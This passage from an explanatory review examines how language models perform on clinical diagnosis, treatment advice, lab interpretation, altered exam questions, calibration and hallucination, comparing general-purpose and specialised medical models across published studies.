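Guidelines for all four diseases recommend a physical examination, preferably as the first step. Llama 2 Chat requested one for 98.1% of patients, OASST for 87.7% and WizardLM for only 63.9%. OASST requested pancreatic enzymes, the main blood test for pancreatitis, for just 56.5% of the patients who had the disease, which partly explains its low score on pancreatitis. The models also often gave a diagnosis without requesting a scan. Omitting tests can harm patients, and in this study it also made wrong diagnoses more likely.

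Hager and colleagues scored treatment advice only for patients whom the model had diagnosed correctly and who had actually received the treatment. Of the 808 appendicitis patients who had their appendix removed, Llama 2 Chat correctly diagnosed 603, and it recommended the operation for 97.5% of those 603. It therefore made both the right diagnosis and the right recommendation for only about 73% of the 808.

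The models' treatment advice was worse for severe illness. They rarely recommended removing part of the bowel when diverticulitis had perforated it, or draining infected dead tissue in pancreatitis. They also often left out antibiotics for appendicitis and a colonoscopy after diverticulitis to check for cancer.

The models performed poorly even at interpreting laboratory results. Hager and colleagues gave them each result with its normal range and asked whether it was below, within or above that range. For instance, a potassium level of 3.1 is low if the normal range is 3.5 to 5.0. Random guessing would be right a third of the time.

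| Model | Low results identified | High results identified |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 Chat | 26.5% | 50.1% |
| OASST | 70.2% | 77.2% |
| WizardLM | 45.8% | 24.1% |

An ordinary program can make this comparison without error. When the researchers used one to remove all normal results before giving the rest to the models, diagnostic accuracy generally improved.

### Changes in wording, order and amount of information

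Small changes to the instructions changed the diagnoses. When Hager and colleagues asked for the "main diagnosis" instead of the "final diagnosis", Llama 2 Chat's accuracy on diverticulitis rose by 7.0 points, while WizardLM's accuracy on cholecystitis fell by 10.6 points.

The models' accuracy also depended on the order of the evidence. The examination, laboratory results and scans can be arranged in six ways after the history, and Llama 2 Chat's accuracy on pancreatitis varied by 18.0 points between the best and worst arrangement, although the information was identical. The largest range was 7.9 points for OASST and 5.4 for WizardLM. This makes the models' clinical decisions unreliable, and a doctor couldn't easily work around the problem, because the best order differed by disease and choosing it would require already knowing the diagnosis.

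More information could also make the models' diagnoses less accurate. Llama 2 Chat diagnosed pancreatitis 21.6 points more accurately from the history and laboratory results alone than from the full record, and cholecystitis 18.5 points more accurately from the history and scans alone. This may be partly because the models could handle only 4,096 tokens at a time. The longest case had 15,023, so the longest records had to be summarised first. Some 2025 models accept a million tokens, which removes that limit, but they may still be sensitive to the order of the information.

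The models also formatted their requests incorrectly once every two to four patients and asked for nonexistent tools once every two to five patients. Many of these errors are easy to catch, but a hospital would need someone to check for them.

### Later models on records from the same hospital

Sarvari and Al-fagih (2025), in *Rapidly Benchmarking Large Language Models for Diagnosing Comorbid Patients*, tested 21 newer models on 1,000 admissions from MIMIC-IV. The patients had many illnesses, averaging 14.4 diagnostic codes each. Each model read the record and listed the patient's diagnoses, and an LLM judge compared the list with the codes on the hospital bill.

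The judge first decided whether each code could be inferred from the record. For example, the records lacked medication lists and heart tracings, so a model could not detect some heart rhythm disorders. The hit rate is the share of diagnoses the model found among those that could be inferred. With GPT-4.1 as judge, Gemini 2.5 had the highest hit rate, finding 5,767 of 5,921 diagnoses, or 97.4%. GPT-4.1 itself scored 96.8%, Claude 4 Opus 95.2% and o4-mini, the lowest, 91.8%.

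These scores are far higher than those in Hager and colleagues' study. The newer models are surely better, but the two tests also measure different things. Hager and colleagues counted only the first diagnosis, while Sarvari and Al-fagih let the models list many and didn't penalise wrong ones, because a hospital bill doesn't include every condition a patient has. Under that scoring, a model that listed forty diseases for every patient could have a high hit rate and still be useless to a doctor. The judge also excluded 8,482 codes in Gemini's run, well over half of the total.

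The choice of judge made a large difference. GPT-4o scored more than 99% with GPT-4 Turbo as judge and 93.0% with GPT-4.1. When the researchers also gave GPT-4.1 a list of normal laboratory ranges, the same GPT-4o answers scored 91.7%. GPT-4 Turbo was sometimes far too lenient. It accepted "chronic pulmonary disease" as a match for heart failure and counted some billing codes for unemployment as correct diagnoses. No clinician checked the grading in this study.

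Google's MedLM was the only specialised medical model in the test. With GPT-4 Turbo as judge, it scored 98.7% with one prompt and 92.9% with a nearly identical one. The second score was the lowest that GPT-4 Turbo gave any model. Sarvari and Al-fagih list two dates for their use of MedLM, almost a year apart, so Google may have changed the model in between.

The models still had trouble with laboratory values. Gemini most often missed low potassium, followed by low blood pressure, dehydration and low blood oxygen. Giving GPT-4o a retrieved list of normal ranges raised its overall hit rate from 91.7% to 92.5%. Among disorders of blood concentration, which often show up as abnormal sodium, GPT-4o found 146 of 226 (65%) without the list and 163 of 228 (71%) with it, a difference that could be due to chance (P = 0.058).

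### The open-ended start of a case

Doctors usually begin with a differential diagnosis, a list of diseases that could explain the patient's symptoms, and use tests to narrow it down. Rao, Esmail and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks*, tested 21 general-purpose models on 29 teaching cases from the MSD Manual, a medical reference work. The information in these cases was much tidier than in a hospital record. The questions covered the differential diagnosis, the choice of tests, the final diagnosis, treatment, and other points of clinical reasoning. The models received each case in steps, along with the earlier questions and their own answers to them.

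Rao and colleagues combined the five accuracies into one figure, the PrIME-LLM score. They plotted each accuracy as a distance from the centre along one of five evenly spaced lines and joined the ends to form a pentagon. The score is its area divided by the area for a perfect model. Each pair of neighbouring lines encloses a triangle whose area is proportional to the product of the two accuracies, so for accuracies a₁ to a₅ the score is

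(a₁a₂ + a₂a₃ + a₃a₄ + a₄a₅ + a₅a₁) / 5

A model with 80% in every category scores 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.64. The models' actual scores ranged from 0.64 to 0.78 of the full area, and Grok 4 scored highest. The share of questions they answered correctly was higher, between 81% and 90%.

The score is meant to reward balanced performance but does so only weakly. A hypothetical model with 60% on the differential diagnosis, 70% on tests, 100% on the final diagnosis and 85% in the other two areas also averages 80% and also scores 0.64. The PrIME-LLM scores are more spread out than the plain accuracies mainly because the formula roughly squares the average. The two measures ranked the models almost identically, with a correlation of 0.98.

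The models did best on the final diagnosis and worst on the differential. According to Mass General Brigham, the hospital group behind the study, every model named the correct final diagnosis more than 90% of the time when it had all the information. But the models often failed more than 80% of the differential diagnosis questions. This failure rate is strict because it counts a list as a complete failure if it omits one expected disease or includes one wrong one. On the ordinary accuracy scores, the gap between the two stages was about 21 points.

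Rao and colleagues conclude that models settle on one answer too early, whereas doctors keep several possibilities open. That fits the hasty diagnoses in Hager and colleagues' study. But no doctors answered the questions in Rao and colleagues' study, so it can't show that they would have done better. The researchers also turned off web search and the optional reasoning settings, which may have lowered the scores. The cases are public, so the models may have trained on them, which could have raised the scores.

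Models optimised for reasoning averaged 0.76, compared with 0.67 for the others, but they had the same weakness at the start of a case.

### Training on hospital notes

Most of the specialised medical models described so far learned from research papers and exam questions. A model trained on hospital notes might be better at reading them. *Do We Still Need Clinical Language Models?* (2023) tests this idea with 12 models and three tasks:

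- In MedNLI, the model decides whether a doctor's statement follows from a sentence in a note, contradicts it or does neither.
- In RadQA, it finds the answer to a doctor's question in a radiology report.
- In CLIP, it marks the sentences in a discharge summary that require follow-up, such as a new appointment or a blood test.

The MedNLI scores below are accuracy, and the others are F1. The researchers fine-tuned every model except GPT-3 for each task, and gave GPT-3 only instructions and examples.

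| Model | Parameters | Main training text | MedNLI | RadQA | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5-Base | 220 million | General | 81.8 | 66.2 | 76.7 |
| Clinical-T5-Base | 220 million | Hospital notes | 85.5 | 71.0 | 79.3 |
| T5-Large | 770 million | General | 84.9 | 70.0 | 77.9 |
| Clinical-T5-Large | 770 million | Hospital notes | 87.2 | 74.5 | 80.0 |
| T5-XL | 3 billion | General | 86.9 | 72.9 | 78.0 |
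| GatorTron | 345 million | Hospital notes | 88.3 | 75.9 | 79.1 |
| BioMedLM | 2.7 billion | Research papers | 87.0 | 69.8 | 81.9 |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | Undisclosed | 80.5 | 61.9 | 15.4 |

The T5 models give the fairest comparison because they share a design. Training on clinical notes improved all three scores at both sizes, and Clinical-T5-Large slightly outperformed a general model almost four times as large. GPT-3's failure matters less today because it is a very old model. GPT-3 scored especially low on CLIP partly because the task had vague categories and badly split sentences.

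GatorTron scored 10 points lower than BioMedLM (which the paper calls by its earlier name, PubMedGPT) on licensing exam questions, but it did better on MedNLI and RadQA with about an eighth of the parameters. BioMedLM did better on CLIP. Knowing medical facts and reading a doctor's note are therefore partly separate skills. This may help explain why Jeong and colleagues' medical models, trained mostly on papers and question sets, did no better on notes than their base models.

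The notes in all three tasks come from the same Boston hospital as the records used to train the clinical T5 models. The models may therefore have learned that hospital's style, or been trained on some of the test notes, though without the answers. Notes from an independent hospital would be a stricter test.

In *Generalist Foundation Models Are Not Clinical Enough for Hospital Operations*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a family of models called Lang1 from scratch on much more data: 80 billion tokens of notes from NYU Langone Health, a hospital group in New York, and 627 billion tokens of web text. They then fine-tuned the models to use a patient's notes to predict death in hospital, readmission within 30 days, length of stay, the burden of other illnesses, and whether an insurer would refuse to pay. None of these is a diagnosis, although predicting a death or a readmission requires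 judging how ill someone is.

They measured performance with AUROC. For a yes-or-no outcome such as readmission, this is the probability that the model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who was readmitted than to one who wasn't, so guessing scores 50%. A revised version of the paper (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives these averages over the five tasks.

| Model | Parameters | Fine-tuned on the tasks? | Average AUROC |
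|---|---|---|---|
| Lang1-1B | 1 billion | Yes | 85.2% |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama | 70 billion | Yes, a small set of added parameters | 80.5% |
| Llama 3.2 | 1 billion | Yes | 72.4% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 671 billion | No | 72.5% |
| GPT-4o | Undisclosed | No | 59.5% |

Lang1-1B did better than far larger general-purpose models on notes from a later period than its training notes, as they would be in real use. Its advantage varied by task. DeepSeek R1 reached 94.2% on predicting deaths without fine-tuning, within two points of Lang1-1B. The gap was biggest on predicting insurance refusals, which probably depend on local billing practice that a general-purpose model has little chance to learn.

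Most of Lang1's ability came from fine-tuning. Before fine-tuning, the model scored between 43% and 56% on the five tasks, which is close to guessing, even though it had trained on billions of words of notes. For readmission, Jiang and colleagues also fine-tuned a version with no earlier training. Compared with that version, the earlier training added 7.0 points in the 2025 paper and 4.7 in the revised one when all the fine-tuning data was used. The earlier training helped more when examples were scarce. With 100 examples, Lang1-1B scored 17.9 points higher than a Llama model of the same size that had continued its training on biomedical literature, which suggests that papers are a poor substitute for notes.

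Jiang and colleagues also tested Lang1-1B on older records from the Boston hospital. After fine-tuning on New York patients, it predicted readmission in Boston with an AUROC of 66.4%, compared with 60.8% for Llama 3.2 1B. Fine-tuning on Boston's own patients raised Lang1's score only to 67.7%, so most of what it had learned in New York also applied in Boston. But when one patient who was readmitted was paired with one who wasn't, it still ranked the wrong patient as higher risk about a third of the time.

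## Exam questions with changed wording

The models that Hager and colleagues tested gave different diagnoses when the same hospital evidence came in a different order. Exam questions allow a more controlled version of this test because each has a known answer. Researchers change something in a question that shouldn't affect a competent doctor's answer, give the model both versions and measure the drop in accuracy.

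In an invented exam question, a 58-year-old man has had a dry cough for three weeks. He started taking amlodipine, atorvastatin, lisinopril and metformin two months ago, and his chest X-ray is normal. Which of the four drugs is the most likely cause? The answer is lisinopril, which belongs to a class of blood pressure drugs well known for causing a dry cough.

| Change | New wording | Correct answer |
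|---|---|---|
| Add an irrelevant sentence | "His aunt's cat takes amlodipine." | Lisinopril |
| Replace the correct option | "None of the other answers" instead of "lisinopril" | None of the other answers |
| Swap generic names for brand names | Norvasc, Lipitor, Zestril, Glucophage | Zestril |

In the second version the man still takes lisinopril, but it is no longer one of the answer options. A doctor who knows that lisinopril can cause a cough should get all three versions right.

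The main studies compare a model's accuracy on all the questions before and after the wording changes, including those it first got wrong. Testing only the questions it first got right can make a harmless change look harmful, because some of those answers were right by chance. Suppose a model reliably answers 60 of 100 four-option questions and picks at random on the other 40. It gets about 70 right. If the new wording makes it pick at random again on those 40, it gets the same 60 right but only two or three of the ten it first got right by chance. Its accuracy on those 70 questions falls from 100% to about 89%, even though the change did no harm.

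### Irrelevant sentences

In *Medical large language models are easily distracted*, Vishwanath, Alyakin and colleagues (2025) added a sentence to each MedQA question. GPT-4o wrote each sentence using a medical term from one of the wrong options. Some use the term in a non-medical sense, such as the star sign Cancer. Others attribute the condition to someone other than the patient, such as a relative or a pet.

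In one question, a boy has painful urination and red urine, and the model must choose the description of the virus responsible. The added sentence is a joke about a novel whose plot is as twisted as single-stranded DNA. GPT-4o called this a "hint" and chose the single-stranded DNA virus, even though it noted that the virus it matched to that description doesn't typically cause urinary infections.

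| Type of model | Number tested | Average drop, non-medical sense | Average drop, someone else's condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose, open | 18 | 10.9 points | 10.6 points |
| Medical, open | 3 | 10.0 points | 9.0 points |
| Proprietary | 8 | 3.8 points | 3.7 points |

Open models are models whose parameters anyone can download. Individual models' scores fell by 1.3 to 17.9 points, and models that scored higher on the original questions tended to lose less.

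Medical fine-tuning made no significant difference overall, although three medical models are too few to show much. Two of them, Meerkat and UltraMedical, were fine-tuned from the same version of Llama 3. Meerkat lost significantly less accuracy than that base model, while UltraMedical lost more, though the latter difference could be due to chance. The training data or method may matter more than whether the training was medical.

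Retrieval often lowered accuracy. Vishwanath and colleagues gave the models a paragraph from *Harrison's Principles of Internal Medicine*, a standard textbook, with each question, and accuracy changed by between −10.3 and +1.9 points. They used the original questions, without the distracting sentences, so the result shows that a textbook paragraph can itself distract a model. It doesn't show whether retrieval would help a model ignore the distracting sentences. Telling the models to ignore irrelevant information had no significant effect.

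The problem also occurs outside MedQA. *Evaluating the performance and fragility of large language models on the self-assessment* (2025) added similar distractions to neurosurgery board questions, and every model tested became less accurate.

In *EXCISE*, Hong, Son and colleagues (2026) made the sentences harder to ignore. A language model wrote several for each wrong option, and they kept the one that pushed it furthest towards a wrong answer. The resulting sentences are closer to a worst case than to ordinary clinical notes. MedGemma 27B lost 8.1 points with Vishwanath and colleagues' sentences and 21.4 with the harder ones. HuatuoGPT-o1-8B, another medical model, lost 9.1 and 19.5. The general-purpose models lost between 7.2 and 13.1 points with Vishwanath and colleagues' sentences and between 20.3 and 29.7 with the harder ones.

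Hong and colleagues also looked for the cause by blocking attention to the added sentence in four models. Average accuracy with the harder sentences rose from 40.8% to 64.4%, close to the score on the original questions. When the added sentence pointed to the correct option instead, accuracy was 78.5%, and blocking attention lowered it to 65.0%. The models were therefore using the added sentence as a clue, whichever option it favoured.

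### "None of the other answers"

Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, replaced the correct option in 100 MedQA questions with "None of the other answers". They kept the 68 questions for which a clinician confirmed that this was now the right answer. They tested six general-purpose models and no specialised medical model. Every model wrote out its reasoning before answering.

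| Model | Correct, original | Correct, changed | Drop in the table | Drop in the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 63 of 68 | 57 of 68 | 8.8 points | 8.8 points |
| o3-mini | 65 | 54 | 16.2 | 16.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 60 | 42 | 26.5 | 33.8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 63 | 40 | 33.8 | 36.8 |
| GPT-4o | 58 | 33 | 36.8 | 26.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 55 | 29 | 38.2 | 38.2 |

The paper's table and text give different drops for three models, probably because someone mixed up the labels. The two models designed for reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, clearly had the smallest drops. DeepSeek-R1's drop was only six questions. The published 95% confidence intervals are little help. They seem to be based on 74 questions instead of the final 68, since their limits are all multiples of 1/74.

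*Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (Lasik, Pokrywka and colleagues, 2026) did include specialised medical models. It made the same kind of change to Polish exams, some of which also exist in English. The results below are for the English version of the final exam for medical graduates, which has five options per question.

| Model | Original | Changed |
|---|---|---|
| MedGemma 27B (medical) | 76.4% | 14.5% |
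| Gemma 3 27B, its base model | 74.6% | 15.7% |
| OpenBioLLM-70B (medical) | 76.8% | 31.4% |
| Meditron3-70B (medical) | 75.9% | 10.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 82.6% | 14.1% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 89.0% | 57.0% |

Four of these models chose the new option less often than the 20% expected from guessing. MedGemma's score fell by almost the same amount as its base model's, which suggests that Google's medical training neither caused nor fixed the weakness.

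These drops are much larger than those Bedi and colleagues found, for at least two likely reasons. The models had to answer without writing out their reasoning, and a program selected the questions to change. The clinician who checked Bedi and colleagues' 100 changed questions kept only 68, so a set that no clinician has checked may include many questions where another option is defensible.

The score of MediPhi, a small medical model, rose from 33.5% to 61.0% on the Polish version of this exam, but Lasik and colleagues found that the model chose "none" too readily. On the English version, its score fell from 63.5% to 20.1%.

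### Brand names and memorised questions

Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models are Surprisingly Fragile to Drug Names in Biomedical Benchmarks*, built a test called RABBITS from 378 MedQA and 348 MedMCQA questions that mention drugs. They replaced generic names with brand names, and two physicians removed questions in which the swap caused an error or ambiguity. Accuracy fell for 21 of 23 models, by about 4 points on average.

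| Model | Generic names | Brand names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 90.4% | 87.4% |
| Llama 3 70B | 76.6% | 69.7% |
| Llama 3 8B | 60.0% | 54.0% |
| Llama 3 8B, first medical version | 80% | 66% |
| Llama 3 8B, second medical version | 85% | 70% |

Some of the smaller drops could be due to chance. GPT-4o's drop on the MedQA part, for example, is seven questions out of 378. A few scores also look odd, such as the 97% reported for the older GPT-3.5, which is well above GPT-4o's score.

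The medical versions of Llama 3 8B lost 14 and 15 points, more than twice as much as their base model. Gallifant and colleagues suggest that such models may be overfitted, meaning they have learned the particular test questions too closely. But the medical versions still beat the base model by 12 and 16 points with brand names, so they kept more than half of their advantage.

The larger models could match brand names to generic names with over 97% accuracy when asked directly, but they may still have learned less about what each brand does. In Dolma, a large public collection of training text, the median generic name appears 136,682 times and the median brand name 698 times. A generic name can also hint at the drug's type. Many drugs of the same type as lisinopril end in "-pril", but its brand name, "Zestril", doesn't. Ai2's *When a model reads a drug's class from its name* (2026) reports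 that, for 12–18% of the drugs studied, the answers of the model Olmo 3 seemed to depend on such word parts. For another 51–59%, its answers showed little sign of knowledge about the specific drug.

Gallifant and colleagues also searched Dolma for the test questions, looking for matching runs of eight tokens. They found overlap for 99.21% of MedQA's test questions and 34.13% of MedMCQA's. If a single match is enough to count, these figures probably overstate how many of the questions are in Dolma, especially for MedQA. An average MedQA question has about 117 tokens and so 110 such runs, many of them stock phrases like "brought to the emergency department because of". An average MedMCQA question has only six runs. *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Answering and Explaining Challenging Medical Questions* (2024) used a different method and found that MedQA was unlikely to be in the training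 data of the models it examined.

The link between overlap and the drops is also unclear. The drops were larger on MedMCQA, although the overlap is greater on MedQA. If models relied on memorised wording, a new drug name might be expected to do more harm on MedQA. Gallifant and colleagues take the smaller drops there as a sign that memorisation protected the scores. Their main evidence is a version of OLMo trained only on Dolma, which lost 3 points on MedMCQA and none on MedQA. But this model scored only 31% on MedQA, which is close to guessing, so it had little accuracy to lose.

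Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026), in *From Small to Large*, tested for memorisation by giving models only the answer options and asking them to write the question. Qwen 3.7 Plus reconstructed the most questions (26.8%), while the two MedGemma models reconstructed 15.5% and 17.9%. Models were 7.4 points more accurate on questions they could reconstruct. However, some options are distinctive enough for a model to infer the question without having memorised it, and easy questions may also be easier to reconstruct. Every model gave most of its correct answers to questions it couldn't reconstruct, so memorisation probably raises the scores somewhat but doesn't account for most of the correct answers.

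### Whether a drop shows a lack of reasoning

Bedi and colleagues argue that a model that reasons should do equally well on the changed questions, so a drop in its score suggests that it matches familiar patterns instead. Gallifant and colleagues also suggest that memorisation may drive the scores. Both arguments depend on the changes not affecting someone who can reason, but neither these two teams nor Vishwanath and colleagues had doctors answer the changed questions. Clinicians checked the questions for Bedi and Gallifant, but that is easier than sitting an exam without knowing what has changed.

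People also find "none of the above" difficult. *None of the Above, Less of the Right* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2025) cites a study in which students' average score fell from 61.4% to 41.8% when "none of the above" was the correct answer. The students weren't doctors, but their scores fell by about 20 points, so a similar fall in a model's score is weak evidence that the model can't reason.

Replacing the correct answer with "none of the above" can also make a question unfair. Tam and colleagues give the example of a question about what to call an unborn animal that has developed the basic structure of its kind. The answer is "a fetus", but once that option is removed, "an embryo" is tempting because it is the stage just before. Models may also compare the options and pick the one that seems least wrong, as *LLMs May Perform MCQA by Selecting the Least Incorrect Option* (2024) proposes. That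 strategy works well in ordinary exams but fails when the correct answer is "none of the above".

Training can remove much of this weakness. Tam and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on general-knowledge questions that included "none of the above". Its accuracy when that was the right answer rose from 28.5% to 57.7%, while its accuracy on ordinary questions barely changed, so it probably already had much of the necessary knowledge. But when "none of the above" was wrong, accuracy fell from 64.1% to 54.7%, so part of the gain came from choosing that option more readily.

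Exam habits could also explain some of the distraction results. Exam writers rarely include irrelevant details, so treating every detail as a clue is a sensible way to pass. In Hong and colleagues' tests, the models' internal calculations usually rated the misleading sentence as the worst fit for the case, yet that sentence still changed the answer. In one example, a model's output called a remark about a parrot a red herring but then used it as a clue.

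The drops in accuracy are much better evidence of poor reliability than of an inability to reason. DeepSeek-R1 still answered 84% of the changed questions correctly, which would be hard to do by recognising familiar answers alone. But patients use brand names and talk about their relatives' illnesses, so a model misled by these details is unsafe whatever the cause. The option "None of the other answers" is less realistic, although a doctor might well ask a model to choose between several diagnoses that are all wrong.

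### Results from newer models

Newer models still have trouble when the correct option is missing. *CLEAR* (Guo, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on cases from *JAMA* and two exam-style benchmarks, and all of them did worse when "None of the Above" replaced the correct answer. On the *JAMA* cases, GPT-5.2 chose "None of the Above" only about half the time, compared with 30% for GPT-4o. When the replacement was "I don't know", GPT-5.2 chose it in 25% of cases.

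There is less evidence on distraction in the strongest 2026 models. Hong and colleagues tested open models with at most 27 billion parameters. The better models in Vishwanath and colleagues' study lost less accuracy, so the strongest current models may also lose less, but this needs testing.

In September 2026, Nananukul and Kejriwal tested twelve models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek V4 Pro, with the answer options hidden. Average accuracy fell from 82.3% to 50.9%, and every model's accuracy fell by at least about 24 points. Hiding the options changes a question more than replacing a drug name does, and some exam questions may have no single answer without them. Accuracy fell most for MedGemma 4B and 27B, by 40.0 and 37.6 points. Google had trained both on practice questions from MedQA and MedMCQA, the datasets that supplied most of the test questions. On the remaining questions, from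 MedBullets, MedGemma 4B's drop was close to average at 28.4 points, but the 27B model's was still larger than most, at 32.3.

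## Confidence and invented facts

In a clinic, a confident wrong answer can do far more harm than "I don't know". Suppose a doctor asks a clinical AI tool for the dose of an antibiotic for a patient on dialysis. If the tool replies that it has no reliable figure, the doctor spends a minute phoning the pharmacist, but a precise wrong dose gives the doctor no reason to check. Models that lack the answer often fail to choose "I don't know" even when it is one of the options. GPT-5.2 usually failed to choose it on Guo and colleagues' *JAMA* cases. Unlike GeneTuring, most medical benchmarks don't count "I don't know" answers separately.

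### Measuring calibration

Calibration is the match between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. If a well-calibrated model gives 100 answers with 80% confidence, about 80 of them are right. The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort the answers into groups by confidence, find the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each group, and average the gaps, with more weight for larger groups:

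ECE = Σ (answers in group / all answers) × |accuracy in group − average confidence in group|

Here are ten invented answers in two groups.

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 6 | 4 | 67% | 23 points |
| 60% | 4 | 3 | 75% | 15 points |

The ECE is 0.6 × 0.233 + 0.4 × 0.15, or 0.20. The model's average confidence (78%) is only 8 points above its overall accuracy (70%), because underconfidence in the second group partly offsets overconfidence in the first. The ECE is larger because it averages the sizes of the gaps, regardless of their direction.

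A low ECE isn't enough to make confidence useful. A model that stated 70% confidence in all ten answers and got seven right would have an ECE of 0, but its confidence wouldn't help a doctor decide which answers to check. AUROC, the measure used for Lang1's predictions, shows how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Here it is the chance that a right answer has a higher stated confidence than a wrong one, with ties counting as half. It is 0.5, the same as chance, for the model that always states 70%, and 0.45, slightly worse than chance, for the model in the table.

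ECE also becomes less reliable when a model states high confidence nearly every time. *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (2026), a study of questions about medical images, points out that the lower-confidence groups then contain too few answers for a good estimate. Its remedy is to report a second measure, with the same number of answers in each group.

### MetaMedQA

Maxime Griot and colleagues introduced MetaMedQA in *Nature Communications* in 2025. They argued that reliable medical reasoning requires metacognition, the ability to judge one's own knowledge, and that language models lack it. Their test adds two options to exam questions in the style of MedQA, "None of the above" and "I don't know or cannot answer". Of its 1,373 questions, 1,096 have an ordinary right answer, 115 have "None of the above" as the right answer, and 162 have "I don't know or cannot answer". The last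 group includes 100 questions about an organ that doesn't exist and others that are malformed.

Two studies also collected a confidence rating for each answer, though none of the four models they cover is a specialised medical model. *Medical LLM Metacognition Is Multidimensional* (2026) covers GPT-5.5 and the much smaller gpt-4.1-nano. Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho (2026), in *Jev in Medicine*, tested GPT-6 Sol and Jev, which assigns a probability to each option instead of writing text.

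| Model | Accuracy | Average confidence | ECE | AUROC | Chose "I don't know" when it was right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4.1-nano | 56.4% | 79.7% | 0.276 | 0.582 | 25.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 84.9% | 91.2% | 0.062 | 0.819 | 56.2% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 82.7% | 97.3% | 0.146 | 0.801 | 8.6% |
| Jev | 74.8% | 81.1% | 0.063 | 0.845 | 10.5% |

GPT-6 Sol chose "I don't know" for only 14 of the 162 questions that have no answer, so it must have given some other answer to at least 86 of the 100 about the invented organ. The 148 it missed make up most of its 237 errors. It gave a confidence of 90% or more for 180 of the 237. On the rest of the test it was right 92.7% of the time, so much of its overconfidence probably comes from the questions that have no answer.

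The format may explain why GPT-6 Sol, surprisingly, did so much worse at this than the older GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 also had to state whether it needed more information, which may have made it more likely to choose "I don't know". GPT-6 Sol only had to pick an option and assign a probability to each of the six. If that is the reason, how readily a model admits it doesn't know depends heavily on how the user asks.

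The same pattern appears on PubMedQA, where "maybe" is the right answer when the evidence is inconclusive. GPT-6 Sol answered "maybe" to about a quarter of the 55 questions that experts had labelled "maybe".

### A test about an invented organ

In *Pattern Recognition or Medical Knowledge?* (2025), Griot, Vanderdonckt and colleagues also built a test around an imaginary organ, the Glianorex. A physician wrote a short account of the organ, its hormones and its diseases. GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each expanded this into a textbook of about 35,000 words and wrote multiple-choice questions from it, 488 in all, which they also translated into French. Those tested on it included two specialised medical models.

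The models averaged 63.8% on questions about a fictional organ, without access to the textbooks. Two physicians answered 100 of the questions and scored 27% each, about what guessing would give. The medical models, Internistai 7B and Meerkat 7B, did better than their base model, Mistral 7B, in English but not in French. Real medical knowledge shouldn't help much with a fictional organ. Meerkat's training data consisted entirely of multiple-choice questions, and Internistai's included some, so the gain in English may well come from exam technique.

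DeepSeek-V3, a general-purpose model, scored 46.5% when Griot and colleagues showed it only the answer options, compared with 70.1% when they included the question. Its written reasoning shows some of the ways it reached its answers. It described one condition as fictional, then worked out an answer from "general medical principles" anyway. Elsewhere it favoured an option because it looked the most "constructed", as right answers in exams often do. It also made up facts. For example, it stated that a certain scan was the most specific test for an imaginary autoimmune disease, which led it to the wrong option.

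Language models wrote this test's questions, and phrasing habits that models share may have made the right options easier for other models to identify than for the physicians. The test also had no "I don't know" option, so guessing was the sensible strategy, whereas MetaMedQA counts the same kind of guess as an error.

### Hallucination in medical and general-purpose models

The largest claimed gap between the two kinds of model comes from *Medical Hallucinations in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (2025). It defines a medical hallucination as output that is false, illogical or unsupported by clinical evidence in a way that could change a clinical decision. The researchers compared seven general-purpose models with four specialised medical models on seven tasks. These match the seven in Med-HALT, an existing hallucination test:

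- Three tasks test reasoning. The model has to judge whether a randomly suggested answer is correct, notice when no option is right, and deal with nonsensical questions.
- Four tasks test recall of the literature, such as giving the title of a paper from its PubMed number or the web address from its title.

The median share of responses without a hallucination was 76.6% for the general-purpose models and 51.3% for the medical ones, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.012). The test statistic implies that the general-purpose model did better in 27 of the 28 possible pairings of a general-purpose model with a medical one.

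Size and age are much likelier explanations. In an earlier version of the study, the medical group consisted of PMC-LLaMA, AlphaCare and MedAlpaca, all built on Llama models from 2023. AlphaCare and MedAlpaca have 13 billion parameters each. The general-purpose group included o1-preview, o3-mini and Gemini 2.0, which came out between September 2024 and early 2025 and are almost certainly far larger. Warner and colleagues excluded such medical models from their own comparison because the models and their base models were too outdated.

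The current version includes MedGemma, which is recent but has at most 27 billion parameters. Medical models such as MedGemma scored between 28.6% and 61.9%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 87.6%, and over 97% when prompted to reason step by step. The researchers conclude that safety comes from broad training and reasoning ability, "not from narrow optimization". That may be true, but to show it they would need to compare each medical model with its own base model, such as MedGemma with Gemma 3. Medical training could still be part of the cause of the lower scores, since fine-tuning a model on facts that are new to it may make it more likely to invent others.

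The tasks are also a questionable measure of clinical safety. Doctors don't need a model to recite PubMed web addresses from memory, because a search engine can find them. Med-HALT's scoring rule gives 1 point for a right answer and deducts 0.25 for a wrong one, so guessing raises the expected score whenever the chance of being right is above 20%. A random guess among four options therefore gains points on average. Under GeneTuring's rule, the threshold is 50%.

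In a second part of the study, seven annotators with medical degrees or equivalent expertise read five general-purpose models' answers about 20 case records from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The models had to put events in order, interpret laboratory results and suggest diagnoses. GPT-4o hallucinated most on putting events in order (24.6%), while o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did not hallucinate on diagnosis. Since none of the five was a specialised medical model, these results don't show the effect of medical training.

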